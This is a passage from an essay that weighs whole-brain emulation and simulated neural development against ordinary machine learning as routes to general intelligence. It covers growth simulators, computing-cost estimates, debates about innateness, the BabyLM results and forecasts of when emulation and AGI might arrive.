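The two routes have more in common if the emulation has to learn. To form a long-term memory, a neuron has to express genes and make new proteins, so part of the process that built the brain continues for life. Over months, adult dendrites grow, retract and add branches. Some synaptic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, change within hours or days, though most last for months. Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating this remodelling would require models of cell mechanics and growth.

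An emulation meant to last for years would therefore contain a partial growth simulation. This simulation would be simpler than a model of an embryo, because few adult neurons divide or migrate. Sandberg and Bostrom expect remodelling to add little computation compared with neural activity. Gene expression changes over minutes to hours, so a model could update it much less often than spikes. Finding the rules that govern remodelling is still harder than simulating it.

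Neural activity helps to wire a mammal's brain, so a faithful model of the brain's growth needs the same rules for neurons and synapses as an emulation, plus rules for how cells divide, move and find each other. At the same level of detail, the developmental route therefore requires more understanding than emulation, and its only advantage is that it requires less measurement. It could still be the easier route, but only if a much less detailed model of growth is enough.

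Hiesinger doubts that a copy of human intelligence could leave anything out. When his interviewer asked about whole-brain emulation, he said it would need "every single one of those molecules". He also said that a simplified system could be more intelligent than a human in many ways, but that it would not have a human's intelligence.

Experiments he described from his own field give some reason to doubt even that claim. Researchers killed half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system, but the surviving cells filled the space and the finished system looked normal. A process that can lose half its cells can probably tolerate some errors in a model of its molecules. This evidence is only suggestive, because losing some cells differs from getting every cell slightly wrong.

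### A fly that has learned to avoid an odour

Suppose a fruit fly has learned to avoid an odour that came with an electric shock. One laboratory tries to copy the fly, and another tries to regrow it.

The copying laboratory kills the fly and scans its brain. The scan captures both the general plan of a fly's brain and the features peculiar to this one, such as any asymmetry in the dorsal cluster neurons. It misses anything that existed only as neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a human emulation would probably have no memory of the time just before scanning, and an emulated fly might likewise lack anything the original learned moments before its death.

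If the laboratory waits, the memory should settle into weakened synapses in the mushroom body, and the scan then has to detect the weakening. Sandberg and Bostrom describe "silent" synapses, which lack one type of working receptor but look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. If the fly's weakened synapses are equally hard to tell from unweakened ones, the copy will have the right wiring but not the memory, unless the laboratory also stained the tissue for the right molecules.

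The growing laboratory reads the fly's genome and runs a model of its ten days of development. If the model is right, the new fly can smell, and it has a mushroom body and dopamine neurons that respond to punishment. It may even avoid some odours because of its inherited wiring, but it has not learned to avoid this one. The lesson did not change the sequence of the original fly's genome, so even a perfect growth model could not recover the memory from that sequence.

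The missing memory is small. In the learning experiment by Minnick and colleagues, 8,377 simulated connections could weaken, so recording only whether each one did would take 8,377 bits, or about a kilobyte. The laboratory could restore the behaviour by giving the new fly the same training, but nobody could repeat a lifetime of such lessons for a person.

Regrowing the fly would lose some of the original's wiring as well as the lesson. Chance helped to wire the original's dorsal cluster neurons, so the new fly might weave where the original walked straight. The laboratory could regrow the new fly exactly, because a computer repeats the same random events when it starts from the same seed number. But it could not regrow the original, because nobody recorded the molecular accidents that happened inside that egg and pupa.

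However, the regrown fly might be better at learning. If the growth model includes working synaptic chemistry, the fly can learn about a new odour. Most current models built from scans have fixed synapses, so such a copy would keep avoiding the old odour even if the experimenters started pairing it with sugar.

### How detailed would the growth have to be?

Researchers have built simulators of neural growth at very different levels of detail. *Comprehensive computational modelling of the development of mammalian cortical connectivity* presents one of the coarsest, a model of a growing sheet of cortex. It compares versions in which the sheet's areas appear one after another, develop together or exist from the start.

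NETMORPH, which Randal Koene and colleagues published in 2009, grows individual neurons but leaves out their genes and chemistry. *Independently Outgrowing Neurons and Geometry-Based Synapse Formation Produce Networks* explains that at each time step, each growth cone has some probability of moving forward, splitting in two or turning. The program makes a synapse where an axon and a dendrite pass close enough to each other. The probabilities stand in for all the molecules that influence a real growth cone.

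*A Morpho-Density Approach to Estimating Neural Connectivity* describes a run in which NETMORPH generated 100,000 neurons of one rat cortical type by simulating 18 days of development. The researchers had only a limited number of real neurons from which to estimate the probabilities, but neurons grown this way closely match the statistics of real ones. Matching statistics is a modest standard, because a network can have realistic averages and still connect the wrong cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also report that neurons' shapes do not reliably predict how strongly they affect each other, perhaps because learning changes the synapses.

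NETMORPH's neurons grow independently, whereas neurons in the fly's eye seem to use their neighbours to guide their growth. *Context-aware modeling of neuronal morphologies* presents NeuroMaC, a program that includes such interactions through rules for what attracts or repels each growing branch. The rules are abstract partly to limit the computation required.

Cortex3D is more biological, with simulated cells that follow internal rules and push against their surroundings. In *Creative Destruction*, researchers used a parallel version of it to simulate how the layers of the cortex form. They gave a few precursor cells a gene network that controlled when their descendants divided, died, specialised and migrated. *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* describes both Cortex3D and NETMORPH as less widely used than other neuroscience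 simulators.

Bauer, Zubler and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks*, grew a working circuit from a single precursor cell. A simplified gene network directed every stage, from cell division to synapse formation. The circuit is a "winner-take-all" network, in which groups of neurons compete and the most strongly stimulated group suppresses the others. This is a small example of the developmental route, with recognisable biology and a useful result. But the circuit performs one basic operation, and the researchers supplied the gene network themselves instead of deriving it from a real genome.

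Modelling the physics inside each cell limits network size much more. *Neurodevelopmental disorders modeling using isogeometric analysis, dynamic domain expansion and local refinement* (2024) models each neuron's moving boundary, the protein tubulin, which supports its branches, and chemicals that encourage growth. Its simulations of interacting neurons contained only two to seven cells and ran for up to 350,000 steps.

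A rough cost for growing a whole fly brain follows from Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for running a human one. They estimate 10²⁶ operations per second for a model of protein concentrations and gene expression, and 10⁴³ for a model of single molecules. They also assume that costs rise in proportion to the number of synapses. A fly has about 50 million synapses, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ times the 10¹⁵ they assume for a human:

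Proteins: 10²⁶ × 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Single molecules: 10⁴³ × 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 5 × 10³⁵ operations per second

A supercomputer that performed 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 25 days to simulate ten days of development with the protein model, and about 7 × 10¹⁵ years with the molecular model.

The protein figure could be far too high or far too low. It assumes a full-sized brain from the first day and 10,000 updates per second, many more than gene expression needs. But it leaves out the rest of the embryo and the forces between cells, and it assumes that researchers already know the rules.

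One run with a known genome might therefore be feasible at the protein level, but a search for a new genome would not be. A million runs at 25 days each would take a single machine 68,000 years, and Plantec and colleagues used more runs than that to tune one small program. Hiesinger says that adding even a "laughingly simple" genome and growth process to an evolutionary search increases the computation needed by orders of magnitude, though he doesn't give a figure.

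Designing new minds by search would require a very abstract model of growth. A cellular-level model looks more promising for reproducing a real animal, since three rules about growth cones were enough to explain the wiring behind the fly's eye. But a model made only of such rules cannot take a genome as input. To predict the effect of a new mutation, researchers would also have to model how genes and proteins produce the rules.

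### Combining scans with growth

Koene attended the 2007 Oxford workshop on emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom proposed using NETMORPH to test scanning software. Researchers would grow simulated tissue in NETMORPH, cut it into virtual slices and use the scanning software to trace the neurons. Because they would already know every connection, they could count the software's mistakes exactly. The test might be too easy, though, if the simulated neurons did not form the tight bundles that make real tissue hard to trace.

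Growth rules could also help repair a scan. Cutting damages tissue, and one microscope that Sandberg and Bostrom describe destroyed strips up to 5 micrometres wide between neighbouring columns. They suggest filling large gaps with generic neurons and connections, generated from models of what such tissue normally looks like. This might keep the emulation working, but the invented connections would hold none of the original brain's memories. They also note that departures from the usual pattern may matter especially when copying a particular person. Such repairs are therefore better suited to a species-generic emulation.

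A more ambitious version would scan only the positions and types of cells, and use a growth model to generate the connections. Kanari, Markram and Shillcock (2018), in *Randomness and structure in artificially generated neuronal networks*, asked how much of a network's structure comes from genes and how much from chance and interactions between growing branches. They designed a simple model to study how the shapes of neurons affect the network they form. A good answer to their question would help modellers decide which connections they could generate and which they had to measure.

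Connectomes can improve growth models in return. Researchers can check a brain grown by the model against a complete map, neuron by neuron, and maps of several animals show how much variation the model should produce. Researchers could also fit growth rules to one part of the fly's brain and test them on another.

Researchers could also scan an infant's brain and let the emulation grow up. They would not have to simulate most of the embryo, and there would be few memories to lose. But a young human brain is still adding and removing many synapses, so the emulation would need good growth rules from the start, as well as an upbringing. The scan would require the brain of a child who had died.

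A newly emerged fly would be a better subject, because its adult wiring is largely in place. Researchers could scan it before it had learned anything about a test odour, then check whether the emulation learned to avoid that odour as quickly as the fly's living siblings did. This would test the learning rules without reading a memory from a scan.

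## Does general machine intelligence need a copied or a grown brain at all?

Most AI developers design an artificial network, give it random weights and train it, without scanning or growing a brain. People who argue about whether this could ever be enough tend to mix up three claims: that no general intelligence of any kind is possible without growth, that a machine needs growth to have an intelligence like ours, and that growth would be more efficient even if other methods also worked.

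### What Hiesinger thinks nobody can skip

Hiesinger argues mainly for the claim about human-like intelligence. In his view, a brain contains an enormous amount of information that had to unfold through time and energy, and learning continues the same process. He told Brain Inspired that artificial networks, by contrast, have an "on switch" that separates their design from their later learning.

He also thinks "human-level" is the wrong goal, because being human, unlike playing chess, doesn't come in levels. In the TechTalks article he suggests that every species has a general intelligence suited to its own survival, and cites the butterfly, whose abilities are all genetically encoded. To make AI human, engineers would have to give it the type of information that makes human brains human, and the only known way to do that is the biological one. He expects ordinary AI to keep succeeding at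 narrow tasks.

The argument from Rule 110 doesn't prove as much as he needs. Even if the only way to find out what a process will produce is to run it, another process might produce an equally good result. For example, someone may have to run a chess program to find out which move it will choose, but a completely different program can win just as many games.

Hiesinger acknowledges that nobody has yet shown evolved, grown networks doing anything that deep learning cannot. TechTalks compares these networks to deep learning before the 2000s, when the theory was sound but researchers lacked the data and computing power to use it. That is a reason to keep trying, but an idea that will never work could also have no results yet.

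### How much should engineers build in?

The psychologist Gary Marcus agrees that brains do not begin blank, but his conclusion is about design rather than growth. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. For a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be almost zero. Marcus points out that a can't be exactly zero. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, so every learner has to favour some patterns over others.

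He thinks humans start with much more than the minimum. Newborns can distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and one study found that fetuses late in pregnancy could tell an upright face from an inverted one. In 2017 he listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, places and causes, and the ability to weigh benefits against drawbacks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was debating him, replied that none of them had to be innate.

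Marcus's main example is DeepMind's family of game-playing programs, which includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go "tabula rasa", by playing against itself. Marcus objects that the programmers had built in the rules, the layout of the board, a tree search that explores possible moves and replies, and convolution, which looks for the same pattern at every position on the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had much less built in, and Marcus predicted that a system able to handle both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than either program. DeepMind's later MuZero played both, and its search used a model it had learned of each game instead of the game's rules. It kept the tree search, so the result supports Marcus on search but not on game knowledge.

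Zador compares the training of artificial networks with a child's experience. One system that answered questions about images needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would take nearly four months to get that many answers. Zador thinks animals can manage with less because evolution has already supplied much of what they would otherwise have to learn. Engineers' training has to replace both evolution and an animal's own learning, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

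Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning because, he says, the formation of rocks might then count as learning too. The dispute is mostly about words, since both men think that evolution provides prior knowledge and that AI could benefit from more of it.

Zador also argues that the "general" in artificial general intelligence is misleading. People want such a machine to have a particular set of human abilities, and he thinks that only something structured like a brain could have them all. He compares this to flight, where an aeroplane is faster than a bird and goes further but can't dive into water to catch a fish. He treats general intelligence and human-like intelligence as the same thing. But many people would call a machine general if it could do most intellectual work in its own way, even if it lacked some human abilities.

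Marcus wants engineers to look for useful machinery to build in from the start, partly by studying children. Zador suggests borrowing wiring patterns from connectomes, so brain scans could supply design ideas without anyone copying a whole brain. Neither says that engineers have to simulate an embryo's development. Innate ability is therefore a reason to grow a brain only if engineers can't build in the same abilities more easily.

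### Learning algorithms instead of wiring

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, with no such head start in knowledge. This part includes the cortex and the striatum (a deeper structure involved in learning from reward), which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10 per cent.

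By "from scratch" he means that these regions' signals are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, like the outputs of a network with random weights. Their learning rules, large-scale layout and settings, such as how fast each area learns, are innate, so the regions are not blank slates. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth and supply the drives. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run away.

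Innate drives can also guide learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but can't produce one. The rest of the bird's brain could learn by trial and error until the brainstem recognised its song as good. The song would be innate in the ordinary sense, even though the bird had to learn it. Byrnes therefore criticises Zador for treating the brain as a single unit when discussing what is innate.

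Byrnes's first main piece of anatomical evidence is that all parts of the cortex look broadly similar, although they do jobs as different as vision and language. One learning algorithm given different inputs would explain this. His second is that the cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny granule cells, which seem to combine their inputs at random on a small scale. If so, the cells that receive these combinations must learn what they mean before they can use them.

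The evidence from babies is harder to interpret because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many other facts the hypothesis has helped him explain, which is difficult for anyone else to check. He is also unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, and expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree.

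If he is right, engineers need the brain's learning algorithm and something like its drives, but not its adult wiring or the process that grew it. He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple because it has to work on almost anything. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which was no use to their ancestors, and he can't see how a vast collection of special-purpose tricks could have produced it. The layout may be more complicated, since one study distinguished 180 areas of cortex, but engineers could copy the important parts from published neuroscience. Some parts seem optional, since people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum.

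### Letting computation do the work

The computer scientist Rich Sutton thinks engineers should build in even less. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

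Sutton concludes that building in knowledge helps at first but eventually holds a system back. He would leave out ideas about space, objects and symmetry, several of which are on Marcus's list, and build in only methods that let a machine discover such things. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost unlimited computation.

Sutton and Marcus both cite Go programs and largely agree on what those programs contained, but Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts it as a general method that makes human knowledge of Go unnecessary. General methods won in all of Sutton's examples, though his account of computer vision includes a partial exception. Vision networks have dropped most hand-designed features but kept convolution, which engineers built in.

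His essay doesn't discuss artificial growth. A computer search for a good growth rule would fit its advice as long as the results kept improving as the search got bigger, but copying an embryo's details because they are biological would not.

### Is training already a kind of growth?

When engineers train a network by gradient descent, they repeat a step like this, often millions of times:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t), d(t))

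Here w(t) is the list of weights at step t, d(t) is a batch of training data, ∇L is the gradient of the network's error on that data, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The program that does this is short, but training takes a great deal of time and energy. Each step starts from the result of the one before, and nobody knows a general way to find the final weights without doing the training. In several respects, training is therefore the kind of unfolding that Hiesinger describes.

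Embryonic development differs from the training of artificial networks in three ways. An embryo adds cells and connections, whereas most artificial networks keep the same layout throughout training. Cells respond to local signals, but the gradient used to adjust a network's weights depends on the error of the whole network. Finally, most of the information in a trained network comes from its data, while an embryo receives very little specific information about circuits from outside.

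Hiesinger regards learning as a continuation of growth, so he would find it hard to deny that training unfolds some information. In the Brain Inspired interview he also says that gradient descent, and the way backpropagation sends error signals through a network, have features of self-organisation. But if training counts as unfolding, AI companies already follow his rule against shortcuts, and the rule gives nobody a reason to build an artificial embryo.

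If training doesn't count, he has to say which important feature it lacks, such as local rules or a changing structure, and show that intelligence depends on it. He could reply that training supplies the wrong type of information. A network that learns from human writing picks up human facts and habits of speech, but it has never had a body or a childhood. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about human-like intelligence, but it doesn't show that a machine needs a childhood to be intelligent in some other way.

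### What networks can do without either

As far as is publicly known, the leading AI systems of 2026 were built without brain scans or artificial growth. One of the hardest tests for them has been ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of the environments. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) puts the best score by a leading AI model at 0.50 per cent.

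Six months after the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. The foundation reports two scores from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Still, 62.7 per cent is strong evidence that a network can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments without being grown as a brain is.

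Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, QbitAI (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. When that tier was introduced in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, though on an earlier version of the problems.

Current systems are less reliable when they work alone for a long time. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both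 results.

According to a summary of *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes believes that today's language models are not AGI, and that the focus on benchmarks hides how far behind they are at planning and carrying out long projects on their own. The results from long tasks fit that description, but they don't show that growing a brain would help. Byrnes himself looks to the brain's learning algorithms and drives for what is missing.

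The claim that any general intelligence needs growth now looks weak. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He also doubted that scaling up existing methods would reach the intelligence of a dog, a mouse or even a spider. Scaling has since taken networks well past a four-year-old, at least in mathematical reasoning. His other examples included building a nest and loading a dishwasher, which neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath tests. Anyone who argues that true generality requires long-term independence would still need evidence that growth provides it.

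Test scores are much weaker evidence against the claim about human-like intelligence, because a machine can get the same answer as a person in a very different way. No score could refute Hiesinger's strictest version of the claim, which requires every molecule that shaped the brain. That version would also matter little to someone who only wanted a capable machine.

### A child's hundred million words

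The best remaining argument for growth is that children need far less language than AI models do. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the most a child might hear by early adolescence. A smaller track allows 10 million. The third challenge also limited how many times a model could train on the same words, because earlier entrants had improved their scores through heavy repetition (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

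| Learner | Words available | Total words, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by early adolescence | Up to about 100 million | About the same |
| BabyLM, smaller track | 10 million | Up to 100 million |
| BabyLM, larger track | 100 million | Up to 1 billion |
| Ordinary large language model | Trillions | Trillions |

A trillion words is 10,000 times the child's 12-year total of 100 million. At that rate, a person would need 120,000 years to hear a trillion words.

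*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several of the best models trained on about as much language as a child encounters, and found that they generally do not reach human performance on tests of grammar. The usual test gives a model two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and checks which one it assigns the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues note that this may be easier than what people do, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

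Making the training data more like a child's has had mixed results. One winner of the 2024 challenge used a mixture in which only about 10 per cent of the words came from speech to children. Putting simple sentences first, or otherwise arranging the material by hand, has not consistently helped. Charpentier and colleagues found that the most effective entries changed the network's architecture or how it was trained. This gives some support to Zador and Marcus's view that a learner's starting design matters, although engineers made these changes without growing a brain.

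Charpentier and colleagues found that the small models, trained on so little data, also did not reliably learn to do a new task from a few examples in their input, an ability that makes large models useful. They cite earlier research in which the circuits needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than even ten passes through 100 million words would provide.

Comparing words alone is unfair to the models in one way, because children also see, touch and talk back. So far, adding some of this has not closed the gap. In the 2025 challenge, models that learned from both text and images remained difficult to train, and models that could interact with a larger "teacher" model generally scored lower than those that learned from text alone. These were crude substitutes for a child's experience, so richer ones might still help. Most of this evidence comes from English, but *BabyLM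 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese.

The comparison is also unfair because it ignores evolution. If Zador is right that training has to replace both evolution and learning, then only some of a model's trillions of words should be compared with the child's 100 million. A large model needs this training only once. It can then often learn a new task from a few examples, and its makers can copy it as often as they like.

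Growing a network might still reduce the training data it needs, since a good growth rule could give it some of what evolution gives a child. But a better architecture could do the same, and so could weights from earlier training. The compressed networks that Shuvaev and colleagues generated had useful abilities from the start without being grown, though they did not always learn faster afterwards.

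Evolving grown networks takes far more computation than ordinary training, but the extra computation might be worthwhile for languages with little recorded text. BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate text and speech in more than 45 languages, has only about a million words for some of them.

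## When could either route deliver, compared with other AI?

A human emulation needs a scan, an interpretation that turns the scan into a working model, and a computer that can run the model. Forecasters usually estimate a date for each and take the latest:

T(emulation) = max(T(scan), T(interpretation), T(computer))

Computers are the easiest of the three to forecast because their price has followed a fairly steady trend for decades.

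### How the 2008 dates have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million computer would be able to run a human brain in real time. For a level 4 model, with spiking neurons and changing synapses, they gave 2019 if hardware improved quickly and 2042 if it improved slowly. For level 5, which adds ion channels and voltages within each neuron, they gave 2033 and 2068. Level 5 takes 10,000 times as much arithmetic as level 4, so these dates imply a tenfold improvement every 3.5 years on the fast trend and every 6.5 years on the slow one.

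The fast trend was wrong. An H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second and rents for roughly $2 an hour, so $1 million would pay for 19 of them for three years. Together they would be about 800 times too slow for Level 4, which required 10¹⁸ operations per second. The slow trend has been much more accurate. It implies 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 2026, less than three times what those 19 chips can do.

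A team at Fudan University in China came closest to a human-sized simulation in 2024, with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. Schons points out that the team cut the number of synapses to an average of 600 per neuron and inferred the wiring from an MRI of one author's brain. The project lacked the other two conditions, a scan and an interpretation.

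### From single dates to probabilities

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated all three conditions as uncertain. His program simulated 100,000 futures, randomly choosing for each the level of detail an emulation would need (centred on roughly level 5), a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future course for computer prices. Serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years and typically succeeded about a decade later. Work on interpretation started at the same time, but how long it took varied much more, because Sandberg found it the hardest part to estimate.

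Among the futures in which emulation arrived, it came by 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. The middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In 20 per cent of all futures, computers never became good enough. Counting those as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent, and even the lower figure assumes that the interpretation problem has a solution.

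The results depend heavily on the inputs. With an older set of computer prices, the median moved to 2059 and the chance of success before 2040 rose to 10 per cent. In *Computing cost floor soon*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Sandberg's price curve has to level off soon, after which computing never gets cheaper. Sandberg describes the output as little more than his own guesses combined, though the model does make them explicit.

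Computers were the last condition to be met in 56 per cent of the successful futures, interpretation in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The order affects how much warning people would get. If computers come last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so everyone can see what is coming. If interpretation comes last, a breakthrough could follow years of apparent failure, when there is already enough hardware to run many copies.

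Newer hardware estimates make the second case more likely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of running one human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or $175 million to $700 million a year, which is within Sandberg's largest budget. The estimate depends on untested ways to save computation and memory. If they work, computers would no longer be the slowest part of the technology to develop.

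### Flies first, people much later

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, reported that scientists estimate full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly could take three to eight years (until about 2029 to 2034). It described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and said it would require something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money.

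If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. His error bars allow for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which would move the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The cost estimate for the human emulation looks especially optimistic, because in the same essay he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage.

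It is also unclear what would count as success. On the memo's reading, Schons means a generic brain whose synapses never change. But Schons lists plasticity among the things an emulation must include, and he describes a model that behaves indistinguishably from a living brain. If he means this harder target, his date is more optimistic than it looks, because nobody yet knows the rules by which synapses change.

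These estimates are not independent. Schons led the 2025 emulation report, an Allen Institute researcher helped write it, and the memo relies heavily on it. The shared estimate of "decades" is therefore roughly one opinion, from people who know the field well and mostly want it to succeed.

### The money, and Stanford's "digital twin"

The memo's guess is that the field's few hundred researchers share a budget in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Most recent large grants in this area pay for mapping, such as mouse connectome work, rather than for building a whole emulation.

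The newest big project, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, has a different aim, despite its name. It began on 2 November, and the team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours each (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for it, with more from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, but Stanford won't disclose the sum. The researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

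Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to record brain activity with two instruments. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to about a millimetre but is slow, while a wearable helmet detects the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but is poor at locating them. The researchers will then train an artificial network to predict how a brain responds to a given scene or task, and eventually to a treatment. They hypothesise that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can.

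That could be very useful in medicine, but it would not copy a brain. A scanner with millimetre resolution blends the activity of thousands of neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same blend. The Stanford team hopes to work out general principles of connectivity, but a wiring map isn't among its stated aims.

The model also would not represent any particular person, since the team will train it on many people. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a popular account of a 2026 review led from the University of Warwick, defines a digital twin more strictly, as a model that represents one living person and changes as new measurements of that person arrive. The reviewers think measuring a brain is now a bigger obstacle than computing one.

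### Forecasts for general AI

Forecasts of general AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic gives odds on an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks separate questions about weak and strong forms of general AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a demanding definition and surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction.

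| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30 per cent by 2027, 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, weak form | One system that passes a Turing test and set exams and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong form | One system that passes a harder Turing test and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
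| Superforecasters | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | First human brain emulation | Late 2040s if all goes well, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | Human brain emulation | 2064, if it is feasible |

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and sees "not much overlap" with the dates for emulation. This holds for the fast forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's medians are almost the same as Schons's date for a human emulation.

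However, the forecasts overlap less than they seem to. The institute's figures are medians, while Schons's is what he expects if things go well. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A machine could also do most intellectual work long before it beat nearly every professional in every office job. So general AI will probably come first, but anyone who finds the slow forecasts convincing can't be very sure of that.

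### Why a superintelligence would still have to wait

If AGI does come first, it might be expected to finish the work on emulation within weeks. The memo's author thinks it would take about a year or more, because much of the work involves growing cells and treating tissue, and each stage depends on the one before:

1. **Learn the update rules, 3 to 12 months.** Researchers, human or artificial, grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them to see what has changed inside. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. At least two batches are necessary, one to find the rules and another to check them.
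2. **Test the method on a mouse, 2 to 4 months.** This means scanning a mouse's brain, running the emulation and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. Every mistake adds weeks or months.
3. **Scan a human brain, 2 to 4 months.** Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, however many machines are available.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. A superintelligence could trace neurons and design experiments far faster than people can, but it would still have to wait for neurons to mature. It might replace many of the experiments with molecular simulations, but simulating a measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making it.

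Some steps could take longer than the schedule allows. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes that combine the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another, and nobody has yet built such a microscope. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 of them. The schedule therefore depends on factories making them during the earlier steps. The eight-week mouse test is also short. An emulation that matched a mouse for that long might still go wrong over a year, and a year-long test would take a full year because the living mouse can't be sped up.

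The reasons for expecting a shorter wait are more speculative. The author doubts that a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, but admits to not having tried very hard to think of one. That is weak evidence about what a much more intelligent system could invent. The author also used the AI model Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing. The estimate in months is best read as an argument that physical steps set a minimum wait, with little confidence in the exact number.

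### What if funding rose a hundredfold?

Much larger budgets could bring emulation forward before AGI arrives. Scanning is easy to divide up, so twelve times as many microscopes can do a year's imaging in a month. Money would also speed up the search for update rules. The memo estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

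In Sandberg's model, funding could help mainly by getting serious work started sooner. If governments began a full-scale programme in 2027, his assumptions would put a working scanner in the late 2030s on average. Interpreting the scans could still take decades longer, because it depends on discoveries that funding cannot guarantee.

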